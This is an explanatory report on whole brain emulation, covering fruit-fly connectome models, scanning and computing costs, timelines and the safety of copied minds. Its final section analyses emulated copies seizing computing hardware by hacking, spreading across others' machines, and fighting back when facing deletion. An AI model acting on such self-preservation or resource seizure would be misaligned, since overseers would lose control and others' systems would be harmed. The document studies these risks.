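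Shiu has since conceded to The Transmitter that the virtual fly is "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it an embodied model. Outsiders cannot fully check it. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that Eon had published the code for the brain model, most of which was already known from the 2024 paper, but not the code that connects it to the body. As of early October 2026, Eon does not seem to have released that code or a paper about it.

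### A better map, and flies that play games

On 3 September 2026, the journal *Cell* published a map that fills one of the gaps in Eon's fly. Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, with Google and others, mapped the whole central nervous system of a male fruit fly, including the nerve cord. The map covers over 166,000 neurons of 11,691 types and about 125 million synaptic connections, according to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026). The team found 262 cell types that only one sex has by comparing it with an earlier map of a female.

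The nerve cord matters because the brain does not control everything. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes another map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in June 2026. The map shows many local circuits that together coordinate behaviour. A brain model attached to ready-made walking software lacks the circuits that move the fly's legs and some of the circuits that decide what it does.

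Within days of the September release, programmers had connected the male fly's wiring to video games. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, used it to play the shooting game Doom. His program converts the brightness and colour of each frame into signals for about 4,100 visual neurons. Activity spreads through the simulated nervous system, and the program converts it into turning, walking and shooting. When the player's character is hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which is meant to teach the simulated fly to avoid damage.

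The copied fly brain hasn't learned much from playing video games. Infobae reports that the character it controlled still could not survive after thousands of rounds. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) reports that Wormuth told the New York Times the fly had killed an enemy but probably hadn't learned that this was how to win. In another demonstration, the fly's wiring controlled Mario, who kept running into a wall. Its developer said she had made it just for fun.

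For these games, the programmers decided which neurons would receive the picture and which would press the buttons, as IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* observes. A neuron that fires the gun in Doom does nothing like that in a fly. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, takes the games as a sign that the brain map is useful in the real world, because a mapped brain can process any kind of input and make working decisions, but this overstates what the fly's brain contributes.

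Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most do not close the loop from sensing to acting. For a fly to play a game by sight, the picture must affect its visual neurons, their activity must travel through the brain to the neurons that control movement, and the resulting move must change the next picture. In one popular video, a fly plays Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Its developer admitted that the system had trained too heavily on a single song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw.

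Other projects put a flexible trained program on top of the connectome, or use backpropagation to train through the connectome itself. Mineault says this makes the fly's wiring irrelevant, which is also the lesson of the digital sphinx. He considers a complete loop through an intact connectome an unsolved research problem.

*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobby project that comes closer to a physical loop. Its simulation of the male fly's nervous system receives images from a webcam and controls a small walking machine. Sensors on the machine send its movements back to the simulated neurons for balance and leg position. According to the page, the Doom and Mario systems have no such feedback from a body, although the simulated fly can see the effects of its moves on the screen. Adding this feedback is an improvement, but the simulated neurons still do not respond as a fly's would, because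 they use the same simple equation as the Shiu model.

### Fish and mice

The larval zebrafish may turn out to be a better test of brain copying than the fly. It has roughly 100,000 neurons and a transparent body, so researchers can watch about 80 per cent of its neurons at once. A benchmark called ZAPBench uses recordings of over 70,000 neurons from a fish doing various tasks to test how well models predict what the neurons will do next. A team is reconstructing the wiring of that fish's brain. Once the team finishes, researchers will be able to check a wiring-based model against most of a brain, which nobody can yet do for a fly. Existing fish models are much more limited. One of them, simZFish, mainly covers the response to visual motion, though its builders have used it to control a swimming robot.

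Mammal brains are much further from being copied. The Blue Brain Project began in 2005 to simulate a rodent's brain. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had related goals and about one billion euros for ten years. Schons credits the effort with useful tools and data, but says that several of its original goals proved harder than expected. Blue Brain published partial models of the rat brain, including one with 4.2 million neurons. That is about 2 per cent of a rat's brain, based on Schons's estimate that rats have about three times as many neurons as mice.

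Modellers of rodent brains had to guess most of the connections from statistics, because as of October 2025 the largest piece of rodent brain imaged in enough detail to map its wiring was about one cubic millimetre. In 2020 Billeh and colleagues modelled about 52,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex, less than a thousandth of those in its whole brain. They inferred the connections from several sets of measurements, then adjusted them until the model's neurons fired like those in living mice. This method is sensible when the wiring is unknown, but matching recordings used to tune a model is weaker evidence of its accuracy than predicting new ones, as the fly model did.

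The mouse simulation on DarwinWafer is much larger, but it has no reported behaviour. Schons found that nobody had yet connected a rodent brain model to a simulated body.

Eon nevertheless plans to emulate a mouse's brain within two years, according to The Decoder. Futurism reports that Alex Wissner-Gross, one of its founders, told his readers that going from the fly to the mouse is a question "of scale, not of kind". Scale alone is a serious obstacle, since a mouse has about 70 million neurons and Schons estimates that mapping each one costs over 1,000 dollars, or more than 70 billion dollars in total. Mapping may become much cheaper, but it would have to do so very quickly for Eon to meet its schedule.

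Fly and mammal brains probably also differ in kind. One fly's brain is wired much like another's, and Mineault explains that this wiring accounts for much of a fly's behaviour, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. The Shiu model succeeded with identical neurons and fixed synapses partly because much of a fly's feeding behaviour is inborn. A mouse that has learned a maze stores what it learned in the strengths of its synapses, and counting synapses may not be enough to recover that memory.

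## What would copying a human brain require, and when could it happen?

To copy a human brain, engineers would need a scan that shows every synapse, rules for how each neuron and synapse behaves and changes, and a computer large enough to run the copy. The scan looks possible but would take thousands of microscopes, and the best design for them doesn't exist yet. The computer would fill a large data centre. The rules are the hardest part, because nobody can tell from a preserved brain how its synapses would have changed as the person kept learning. Researchers in the field think a human copy is a few decades away, and AI will probably match human abilities sooner by other methods.

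### Scanning the brain

A synapse is a few hundred nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers need images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across to follow those fibres and find every synapse. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 litres, so at 10 nanometres its image would contain about 1.2 × 10²¹ voxels.

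The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Allowing for pauses to change samples and make repairs, each averages at most about 200 million voxels a second, or 6.3 × 10¹⁵ a year. Imaging a human brain would therefore take about 190,000 microscope-years, or 38,000 microscopes working day and night for five years.

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of these microscopes would need about four years to scan a mouse brain, or 80 microscope-years. They project this from the microscopes' speed, not from a completed scan. They also say that a five-year mouse scan would take 40 to 50 microscopes, which is about three times as much work. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, a human brain would need around half a million microscope-years. Using larger voxels, 20 nanometres across, would cut the number of voxels to an eighth. The human total would then be about 24,000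 microscope-years by the lower mouse estimate, but the thinnest fibres would be harder to follow.

The cost is just as uncertain. An advanced electron microscope costs between half a million and 10 million dollars, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about the same. Buying and maintaining 38,000 microscopes would therefore cost 38 to 760 billion dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues also give a running cost of 1,000 to 5,000 dollars an hour, which would bring the total to between 1.7 and 8.3 trillion dollars. A project of this size would presumably pay much less per hour than a single laboratory, so the first range is probably the better guide.

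Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Researchers soak brain tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue evenly, so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve details that were previously too small. In 2025 a team using a method called LICONN expanded mouse tissue about 16-fold in each direction and traced its neurons about as accurately as the best electron microscopy allows. The team imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that pace, one microscope would take about 890,000 years to image a human brain.

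LICONN used a standard microscope that was not built for speed. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records voxels 56 times as fast, but at a resolution far too coarse to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine the speed of one with the detail of the other, the total would drop to about 16,000 microscope-years:

| Method | Microscope-years for a human brain | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
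| Electron microscopy, 10 nm voxels | 190,000 | The microscopes exist; the largest human sample is about 1 cubic millimetre |
| Electron microscopy, 20 nm voxels | 24,000 | The same microscopes, with more risk of losing thin fibres |
| Expansion microscopy at LICONN's speed | 890,000 | Shown on a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain |
| Expansion microscopy at ExA-SPIM's speed | 16,000 | No microscope yet combines this speed with enough detail |

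ExA-SPIM microscopes cost 175,000 to 250,000 dollars each, so 16,000 of them would cost about 3 to 4 billion dollars and could finish the scan in a year. That total excludes staff, chemicals, data storage and tissue handling. Handling the tissue would be awkward because, at 16-fold expansion, a human brain becomes about 5 cubic metres of soft gel.

X-ray imaging is much faster, but it doesn't yet show enough detail. A collaboration called SYNAPSE can image a cubic millimetre a minute, which would cover a human brain in a little over two years. Its target resolution is only 300 nanometres, about the width of a synapse, so it will map cells and long-distance fibres but not individual connections.

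Tracing the neurons through these images would be a far bigger job than it was for the fly. A fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them may join it to the wrong cell. In the cubic millimetre of human brain that researchers have imaged, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting the software's mistakes. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 150 million people a year of full-time work. A new AI system called PATHFINDER reportedly makes this correction 84 times faster, which would still leave nearly two million person-years. (Most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, and may be easier to trace than those in the sample.)

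Some researchers hope to avoid most of this checking by giving each neuron a molecular barcode, a combination of proteins that identifies it wherever it appears. Software could then recognise a neuron on both sides of a damaged slice. But cells have to make these proteins while they are alive, usually after a virus delivers the genes, so a person would need the treatment before death. Zanichelli and colleagues report that a virus injected into the blood reaches at most about a fifth of brain cells.

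Compression could make the images of a human brain small enough to store. The raw images would take up more than two zettabytes, while all the digital storage in the world totals about 16 zettabytes by one estimate. Researchers have compressed such images 128-fold without harming the tracing. The same compression would reduce the images of a human brain to about 20 exabytes, which the largest technology companies can probably store already.

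### How neurons respond, and how they learn

Besides the wiring, engineers need to know what each neuron does with its inputs. Over a few milliseconds, neuroscientists understand this well. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a nerve fibre of the squid produces a spike, and modellers still use their equation:

C dV/dt = I − g₁m³h(V − E₁) − g₂n⁴(V − E₂) − g₃(V − E₃)

Here *V* is the voltage across the cell's membrane, *C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and *I* is the current from other cells or an electrode. The last three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each *g* measures how easily one of these currents can flow, and each *E* is the voltage at which that current stops. *m*, *h* and *n* change with the voltage and describe how far the channels are open. Sodium rushes in and drives the voltage up, then potassium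 flows out and brings it back down.

Modellers still have to find the right constants for every type of cell. Electron microscopy shows a neuron's shape but very little about its channels and receptors, the proteins that largely determine those constants. Expansion microscopy can label about 20 proteins in the same tissue and may supply some of the missing information. Researchers also know how to test living human neurons in tissue that surgeons have removed from patients, though the work is slow.

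Synapses also change over slightly longer periods, and simple models describe this reasonably well. In the Tsodyks–Markram model, for example, a synapse has a limited supply of chemical messenger. If each spike releases half of what is left, three spikes in quick succession release 50, 25 and 12.5 per cent of the full supply. The supply refills when the spikes stop.

Learning over hours and days is much harder to model. Rules based on spike timing capture part of it, but the simple versions fail when neurons fire in rapid bursts. Lasting memories also depend on long chains of chemical reactions inside the cell, which Zanichelli and colleagues say are difficult to follow in living tissue. Sleep, stress and hormones affect how well people learn, but a rule based only on spikes does not include them.

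A destructive scan can't show how synapses change with experience, because it captures each synapse only once. If a woman burned her hand on a stove as a child, a scan of her brain might reveal a strong synapse on the path between seeing a stove and feeling afraid. Either the burn or years of warnings from her parents could have produced it. Different learning rules could fit the same scan but make her copy react differently to the next burn.

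Recording from the living brain would help, but it is very limited in humans. Surgeons have recorded up to about 100 individual neurons at once with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Scanning methods such as fMRI cover the whole brain but average over hundreds of thousands of cells. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings of every neuron in a human brain as "permanently out of reach", although elsewhere they limit the claim to current and near-future technology.

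The proposed solution is to study small animals first. Researchers would record nearly all the neurons in a worm, fish or fly, switch some of them on and off, and then map the same animal's wiring and molecules. If they learned to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure, they could apply the method to a human scan. The plan is sensible, but human neurons may follow rules that a fly's do not. Even for the worm, one analysis suggests that a highly accurate model learned from recordings alone would need almost ten times as much data as now exists.

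### What could a copy do if it couldn't learn?

If the learning rules remain unknown, engineers could still build a "frozen" copy whose synapses never change permanently. It would keep the person's existing knowledge and skills. It could probably follow a conversation for a short time, because the brain holds recent information partly in its ongoing activity and in brief changes at synapses, but it would then forget what had been said. The closest human comparison is severe amnesia, but many people with amnesia can still learn new physical skills, and the frozen copy could not.

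Such a copy might be useful for short tasks. If it stayed coherent for long enough, its operators could start it from the same saved state each morning, brief it and ask for an hour's work. But it could not spend a year becoming an expert in a new field.

A copy with slightly wrong learning rules might be harder to assess. It could pass every test on its first day and then drift over several months, much as long-term use of a drug can change someone's mood or memory. Engineers would have to run the copy for months to detect the drift, with no recordings of the original brain's later life for comparison.

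### Copying without understanding

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, thinks Sandberg and Bostrom's approach of copying a brain without understanding it is impractical. His example is a chip that plays the video game Pong.

Suppose an engineer who does not know how such a chip works tries to copy it from detailed photographs. The photographs show the wiring, but not each transistor's temperature, small leak of current or slightly different switching speed. An engineer who knows that the chip treats every voltage as either a one or a zero can ignore nearly all of these details. Without that knowledge, the engineer has to measure and model everything, and any error may stop the game from running. If the copy then shows a blank screen, the engineer has no good way to tell which part is wrong.

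The animal results give Byrnes some support. Nobody has made a faithful copy of the worm's brain from its wiring, and even the more successful fly model depended on earlier studies of how the fly feeds. Shiu and colleagues needed those studies to set the model's one adjustable number. They chose a value at which strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing neurons would make the feeding neuron MN9 fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

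The fly model also shows that partial understanding can be enough, since it predicted the effects of neurons it had not been tuned on before anyone had explained the whole fly brain. Byrnes is probably right that copying a human brain will require far more knowledge of how the brain works than the original bet suggested, but it is less clear that it will require a full theory of human intelligence.

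### Running the copy

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale emulation would need roughly 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations a second and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The data behind their report give a more exact figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁹ for a model in which each neuron has five compartments and follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equation.

Nearly all of that work goes into updating synapses. The model updates each synapse 10,000 times a second, using about 8 operations each time. For 170 trillion synapses, this comes to 1.36 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. The neurons add only about 3 × 10¹⁷, bringing the total to about 1.4 × 10¹⁹. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind this model needs. Its much higher advertised speeds apply to the dense blocks of numbers used in ordinary AI. At 67 trillion operations a second per chip, the model would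 need about 209,000 chips.

Arithmetic is only one of the limits. At 16 bytes for each synapse, the brain's connections would fill 2.7 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The chips would also have to read all that data 10,000 times a second:

| Limit | What one copy needs | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second | 209,000 |
| Memory size | 2.7 petabytes | 34,000 |
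| Reading from memory | 27 exabytes a second | 8 million |

Most of the reading that would require eight million chips for one person is unnecessary, because human neurons at rest often fire only about once a second. A program could skip most of the work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, as neuromorphic chips do. The arithmetic would then require roughly 5,000 H100s, or more once communication between the chips is included. The program would still need just as much memory, because idle synapses have to be stored too.

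Memory would therefore be the limiting factor, and each copy would need about 34,000 H100s. At two dollars an hour for each H100, a copy would cost 68,000 dollars an hour to run. If the world had 100 million H100s and used one per cent of them for this purpose, it could run 29 copies. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so a copy would need about 9,400 of them, and a million could hold just over 100 copies. These figures leave out long-term learning, which might double the data stored for each synapse and halve the number of copies.

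Neuromorphic machines might use less power. Judging by synapse count alone, a human brain would need about 1,300 of Intel's Hala Point systems, which would draw at most about 3.5 megawatts in total. The chips in 34,000 H100 systems would draw about 24 megawatts. But Hala Point's neurons are much simpler than those in the H100 estimate, and the fly simulation showed that real brain wiring fits poorly on such chips, so this comparison overstates the neuromorphic advantage.

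Researchers have already run models with as many neurons as a human brain. The largest that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the Digital Twin Brain, had 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 GPUs. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. Its builders took its wiring from low-resolution brain scans and statistics, so it shows that computers can run a model of this size but doesn't copy anybody's mind.

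A copy that ran much faster than a person would be even harder. If the simulation takes 10,000 steps per simulated second, a copy at normal speed has 100 millionths of a second for each step. At ten times normal speed it has 10 millionths, and at a hundred times it has one millionth, which is about as long as a message takes to travel between machines in a data centre. On present hardware, a detailed copy might run a few times faster than a human but almost certainly not hundreds of times faster.

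Engineers could reduce the computation a copy needs by dropping the weakest synapses or by training an ordinary neural network to imitate the emulation. The reduction might be very large. But a network trained on the emulation's outputs might be only a simulation of the person.

### When could it happen?

In May 2026 the Allen Institute in Seattle published an article about the State of Brain Emulation report, which Anton Arkhipov of the institute co-wrote. The article estimates that full emulations of a fly and a larval zebrafish are three to eight years away (2029 to 2034), and that a human emulation is "likely a few decades" away. It adds that a human emulation would need an entire data centre and an unprecedented amount of money.

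Progress towards copying a human brain will depend heavily on work with mice. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a serious mouse programme to cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and they think a successful mouse emulation would probably lead to huge investment in a human one. Funding for earlier steps is unreliable. In 2023 the United States government began a $150 million programme to develop brain-mapping methods, but changes in its priorities in early 2025 seem to have affected one of the largest projects, a map of 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain.

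Nobody seems to have surveyed a large group of experts about human brain emulation. The closest evidence is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which asked 67 researchers and forecasters when a computer of any kind would first have subjective experience. The median answers were a 20 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Participants thought brain simulations were the type of system most likely to be capable of subjective experience in principle, but they expected AI based on machine learning to have it first.

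A conscious copy of a brain would count as one of these digital minds, so the chance of such a copy by 2050 should be lower than 50 per cent on the survey's figures, perhaps much lower. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important, which is another reason to think the dates are too early.

In the same survey, 89 per cent of participants thought that digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Some may have answered this way simply because they were confident that AGI is close. Still, there is a strong case that AGI will come before a copy of a human brain. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and their systems improve every few months, while brain emulation has a few hundred specialists, who have not yet finished emulating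 a fly's brain. An emulation also has to reproduce a particular brain in detail, whereas developers of other AI can use any method that works.

AGI could then make emulation possible much sooner. AI already does much of the work of tracing neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to automate most of the remaining corrections. A more capable system might also design better microscopes, choose the most useful experiments and work out the learning rules from the results. People who expect such help can reasonably think that "a few decades" is too long an estimate.

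Some of the work would take time, however clever the AI was. Factories would have to build thousands of microscopes. Neurons grown in a dish need weeks or months to mature before anyone can use them to study learning. Engineers would want to copy a mouse, and perhaps a monkey, before destroying a human brain to scan it, and would have to watch those copies for months to see whether the copies learned normally. Even if nearly everything worked the first time, the work would probably take at least a year from the arrival of AGI, and several years seems more likely.

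Emulation could come first if progress in other AI stalled or governments halted its development for a long time. Emulation researchers would then lose the help they expect from more advanced AI, and the estimate of a few decades would be more believable.

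## Would a faithful copy of a human mind be safe?

A faithful copy of a decent person would probably be safer than an equally capable machine whose aims nobody knows. It would still be more dangerous than the person, because someone could run it at five times normal speed, duplicate it in an afternoon or restart it from a saved file. The danger would depend mostly on how cheaply copies could run and who controlled them.

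### Three reasons to trust a copy

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, considers three reasons a copied brain might be safer than an AI that programmers build from scratch, and has doubts about all of them. The reasons are that people understand human abilities better than those of such an AI, that the copy would inherit human motives, and that machines would overtake people more slowly.

The first reason holds up well as long as nobody alters the copy. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies and could screen a copy for them. But Bostrom doubts that knowing what a mind can do today would tell anyone how it will respond when engineers try to improve it. Careful programmers might design an AI whose responses are easier to predict.

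That comparison now favours the copy more than it did in 2014, because companies are not building the transparent AI that Bostrom had in mind. Developers train their AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, and they cannot predict how a system will behave from its connection weights. They do, however, have years of experience with such systems, which nobody had then.

Bostrom allows that a copy would be more likely to want what humans want than to care only about making paperclips. How reassuring this is depends on one's view of human nature. People can be selfish and cruel, and even someone chosen for exceptional virtue might behave differently with greatly enhanced intelligence and a chance to rule the world. Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, make a similar point about copying an exemplary mind such as Gandhi's. Most people never get the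 chance to dominate everyone else, so their good conduct is weak evidence of how they would act if they did.

*Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on Bostrom's book, raises the further possibility that a copy would need to be more accurate to keep a person's values than to do useful work. A company that copied a good accountant could stop improving the copy once it did the accounts correctly, even if it had lost some of the original's honesty or sympathy.

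Bostrom finds it unclear why the third reason, a slower rise, should be true. A copy would use computers less efficiently than other AI could, so it would have less spare hardware to expand into when it first worked. Copies would also outdo people mainly in speed and numbers, whereas an AI might turn all the available hardware into one far more intelligent mind. But *Superintelligence 27* suggests that progress in emulation could be unusually abrupt, presumably because a copy gains most of its value only once it is finished.

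For a copy made soon, the slow rise is the best supported of the three reasons. By the previous section's estimate, a million of Nvidia's newer chips could hold only about 100 copies. Eth expects the brain's messy structure to slow attempts to improve it, which would give people time to stop a dangerous copy. Bostrom adds that emulation needs so much preparatory work, such as building scanning facilities, that outsiders would notice it in advance. The advantage of a slow rise would shrink if a more capable AI found a way to run the same mind on far fewer chips.

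### How one person's labour multiplies

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a copy of a human mind could run at up to about five times normal speed. At that top speed, a copy of the woman who burned her hand on the stove would complete about five of her working years in each calendar year, if it spent the same share of its time on sleep and holidays as she does.

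Its operators could get more work from it by never letting it tire. Salamon and Shulman note in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that a digital person could save a copy at a moment of peak productivity and return to it later. If the operators reloaded a rested copy after every shift, it could work around the clock for 43,800 hours a year, or about 23 of her working years. But each reload would erase whatever the copy had learned during the shift, so this method would suit routine work much better than research.

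At the previous section's price of 68,000 dollars an hour, one copy costs about 600 million dollars a year to run:

| | Copy that rests and remembers | Copy that restarts after each shift |
|---|---|---|
| Working years from one copy, per year | 5 | 23 |
| Working years from 100 copies, per year | 500 | 2,300 |
| Cost of each working year | $119 million | $26 million |

At these prices, running 100 copies would cost far more than hiring the 500 people whose work they could do. If the cost fell a thousandfold, a working year from a copy that remembers would cost 119,000 dollars, within the range of a skilled professional's salary. The owner could then staff a whole organisation with copies of one person.

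More copies cannot always replace more speed. A hundred copies can try a hundred designs at once, but after a year none of them has thought about the problem for more than five years. If each step of the work depends on the one before, only speed helps. The copies would also share the woman's blind spots, so all of them might miss a mistake she tends to overlook.

### Power in the hands of one person's copies

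A group of copies of the same mind would have much less reason than ordinary conspirators to fear that one of them will talk, at least at first, because they would all start with the same loyalties. Salamon and Shulman warn that such a group could take over large amounts of computing hardware, either by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy might accept deletion if it knew that hundreds of nearly identical copies would carry on. Shulman thinks such groups could override other people's values, though their discipline might also help solve global problems that need cooperation.

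That unity might not last long, because copies start to differ as soon as they have different experiences. A hundred copies who all remember owning the same house might quarrel over it. Operators could prevent this by restarting the copies often, which would make the group more obedient but also give the operators more power.

The person copied might not control the copies. *“Evicting” brain emulations* predicts that investors would copy whoever offered the best return, and that most of the wealth might go to the investors instead of the copies. Copies who expected more productive rivals to replace them could turn to politics or violence to survive. Even a copy of an ordinary person might well fight back if it faced deletion.

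Governments and armies would also find uses for copies. The Observer Research Foundation (2026), an Indian think tank, warns that digital minds could increase the risk of escalation by making decisions faster than people do. It adds that when identical minds run on several computers, it is hard to tell which one is responsible for an act.

### How a copy's values might change

A copy could edit its own mind far more easily than a person can. Eth accepts that every edit might change the copy's values, but expects copies to avoid becoming people they would not want to be. This reluctance gives some protection against large changes, but less against a series of small ones. A copy might make itself slightly less anxious, judge the next edit with that altered mind, and eventually approve a change that the woman it was copied from would have refused.

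Competition could discourage companies from being cautious about editing copies. If a rival's copies worked better after losing some of their interest in family or friendship, a company that refused to make the same edits might lose business. Salamon and Shulman warn that this kind of competition can erase values, and that an edited brain can quickly become inhuman.

Even an unedited copy could change because of how it lived. At a thousand times normal speed, it would wait nearly 17 hours for a reply that took its sister one minute. At five times normal speed, an hour's visit would last five hours for the copy, and its sister's speech would seem very slow. Operators could slow the copy down for conversations, but it would then get less work done. Long isolation harms ordinary people, and a copy whose only company was other copies of itself might gradually stop caring what anyone else thought.

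The copy's simulated body matters too. Zanichelli and colleagues note that an emulation needs signals from a body, including hormones, as well as sights and sounds. If the simulated hormones were wrong, an accurate copy of a calm woman's brain might be constantly irritable and might also suffer.

### Would copies make the arrival of other AI safer?

Even if copies arrived first and caused no disaster, people could still build other kinds of AI, which Bostrom expects to become more powerful than any copied brain. The world would then go through two dangerous transitions. If the other AI came first, copies would add little danger, because the AI would already have made them obsolete for most purposes.

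Let *a* be the risk of catastrophe if other AI comes first, *e* the risk from the arrival of copies, and *b* the risk from other AI once copies exist. The total risk on the copies-first path is:

e + (1 − e)b

Copies-first is safer only if this total is less than *a*. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the arrival of copies carries a 5 per cent risk:

| Risk if other AI comes first (*a*) | Copies-first is safer only if the later AI risk (*b*) is below |
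|---|---|
| 5% | impossible |
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 47.4% |

Someone who puts the AI risk at 10 per cent would need copies to cut it almost in half before favouring a copies-first approach, while a small improvement would be enough for someone who puts it at 50 per cent. Bostrom also concludes, without using numbers, that copies-first looks attractive only to people who are quite pessimistic about humanity's chances of handling AI on its own.

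Copies might reduce the later risk by giving careful people more time. Bostrom imagines a project with a six-month lead over its rivals, whose copies run 100,000 times faster than people. They could do 50,000 years of work on AI safety before anyone caught up. Salamon and Shulman use the example of the four-year American lead in developing the atomic bomb, which would give copies running 1,000 times faster than people 4,000 years of work.

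These are enormous amounts of time, but they depend almost entirely on how fast the copies run. At five times normal speed, Bostrom's six months become two and a half years and the four-year lead becomes 20 years. That would still be useful, but it is a much weaker reason to accept an extra transition.

Eth gives two other reasons to favour copies-first. The first people copied might be unusually ethical, since most people would rather copy someone better than themselves, especially under worldwide scrutiny. Fast copies could also give an AI far more feedback about human values than ordinary people can, though each working year of a copy's time would cost 119 million dollars, so asking ordinary people would be much cheaper. Eth acknowledges that market forces could outweigh the preference for ethical people, and that fiercer competition among copies might lead companies to neglect safety.

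The argument matters less if AGI comes before a human copy, which is likely, as discussed in the previous section. The AI transition would then be under way or over by the time the first copy ran. Copies could help with it only if AI progress stopped long enough for emulation to catch up.

### When should the first copy arrive?

In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) ask whether brain emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and what policy could do about them. They conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the research advances.

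Broadly, they think it would be safer to copy a human mind sooner, because slower computers would make the change more gradual. If the first copy needed a whole data centre, the second would have to wait for another one. Laws, wages and armies would have some time to adjust. If the first copy came when a cheap computer could run one, millions might appear within weeks.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Scans would pile up while researchers worked out how to run them, so copies of many different people could start running at about the same time. If neuroscientists understood brains first, copies of the first person scanned could fill all the available computers before anyone else's scan was ready. A larger starting population presumably makes it harder for one person or clan to dominate.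 They warn that this prediction depends heavily on the scenario.

Much of the remaining risk depends on computer security. If owners can protect their processors, anyone who wants more copies must buy or rent computing time, and emulation is comparatively safe. If attackers can easily steal that time, a single copy could spread across other people's machines. Governments might then fear that a rival's copies would seize their computers first, and Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be more likely to destabilise relations between countries.

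Whether research should be open also depends on how secure computers can be made. Eckersley and Sandberg think that open research would make emulation safer if computers are secure, presumably because many groups could develop copies at a similar pace and none would gain a decisive lead. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, publishing the methods may instead help people who steal computing time. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively believe that computers can be made secure enough, so they favour open science and open-source software for emulation.

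### Do those assumptions still hold in 2026?

The case for an early start still holds despite the growth in computing since 2014, but some of the benefit has already been lost. A copy made today would need tens of thousands of chips, so the change would be gradual. Meanwhile, AI companies are building data centres that could run copies later. If the number of copies that the world's computers could run doubled every two years, it would be about a thousand times larger after a 20-year delay.

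Scanning also looks likely to come before understanding, which is favourable by their standard. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between how well researchers can map large connectomes and how well they can record their activity, which is much more limited. If that continued in humans, scans would exist before anyone knew how to run them properly. But AI might close the gap quickly, and nobody has yet scanned a whole human brain.

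Their assumption about security is more doubtful. AI systems have become good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, though defenders can use the same systems to find and fix them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) discusses features of cyber conflict that would worry anyone guarding a copied mind, including low barriers to entry, advantages that do not last and attackers who keep trying after they fail.

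AI companies already face the risk that someone will steal their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) includes a paper on how to secure them. A copied person would also be a file that someone could steal and run. A thief could question the copy, restart it when it refused to answer, and try again until it gave in.

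At first, the size of the file would make it hard to steal and use. At 2.7 petabytes, it would take about 25 days to download over a 10-gigabit connection, and the thief would then need a large data centre to run it. Few groups other than governments and the biggest companies could manage that, and if the thief stole the computing time, someone would probably notice. Smaller files and cheaper chips would gradually make the theft easier.

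The case for full openness is therefore weaker than it was in 2014. Laboratories could still publish methods for checking copies while keeping the scans heavily secured. Whether they should publish the rest of their work also depends on a separate danger, which is what other AI developers could do with it.

### Whom to copy first

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, liken choosing the first person to copy to choosing a god. They assume the first copy will quickly become far more intelligent than anyone else. That seems unlikely at present costs. The person investors copy most often may matter more than the person they copy first, though the first choice would still set an example.

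Feygin and colleagues' ideal candidate dislikes conflict, values close relationships, has long been satisfied with life, cares about other people's welfare and has little desire for power. They also want a competent researcher, just as NASA wanted astronauts with scientific or engineering backgrounds. They reject choosing the candidate by popular election.

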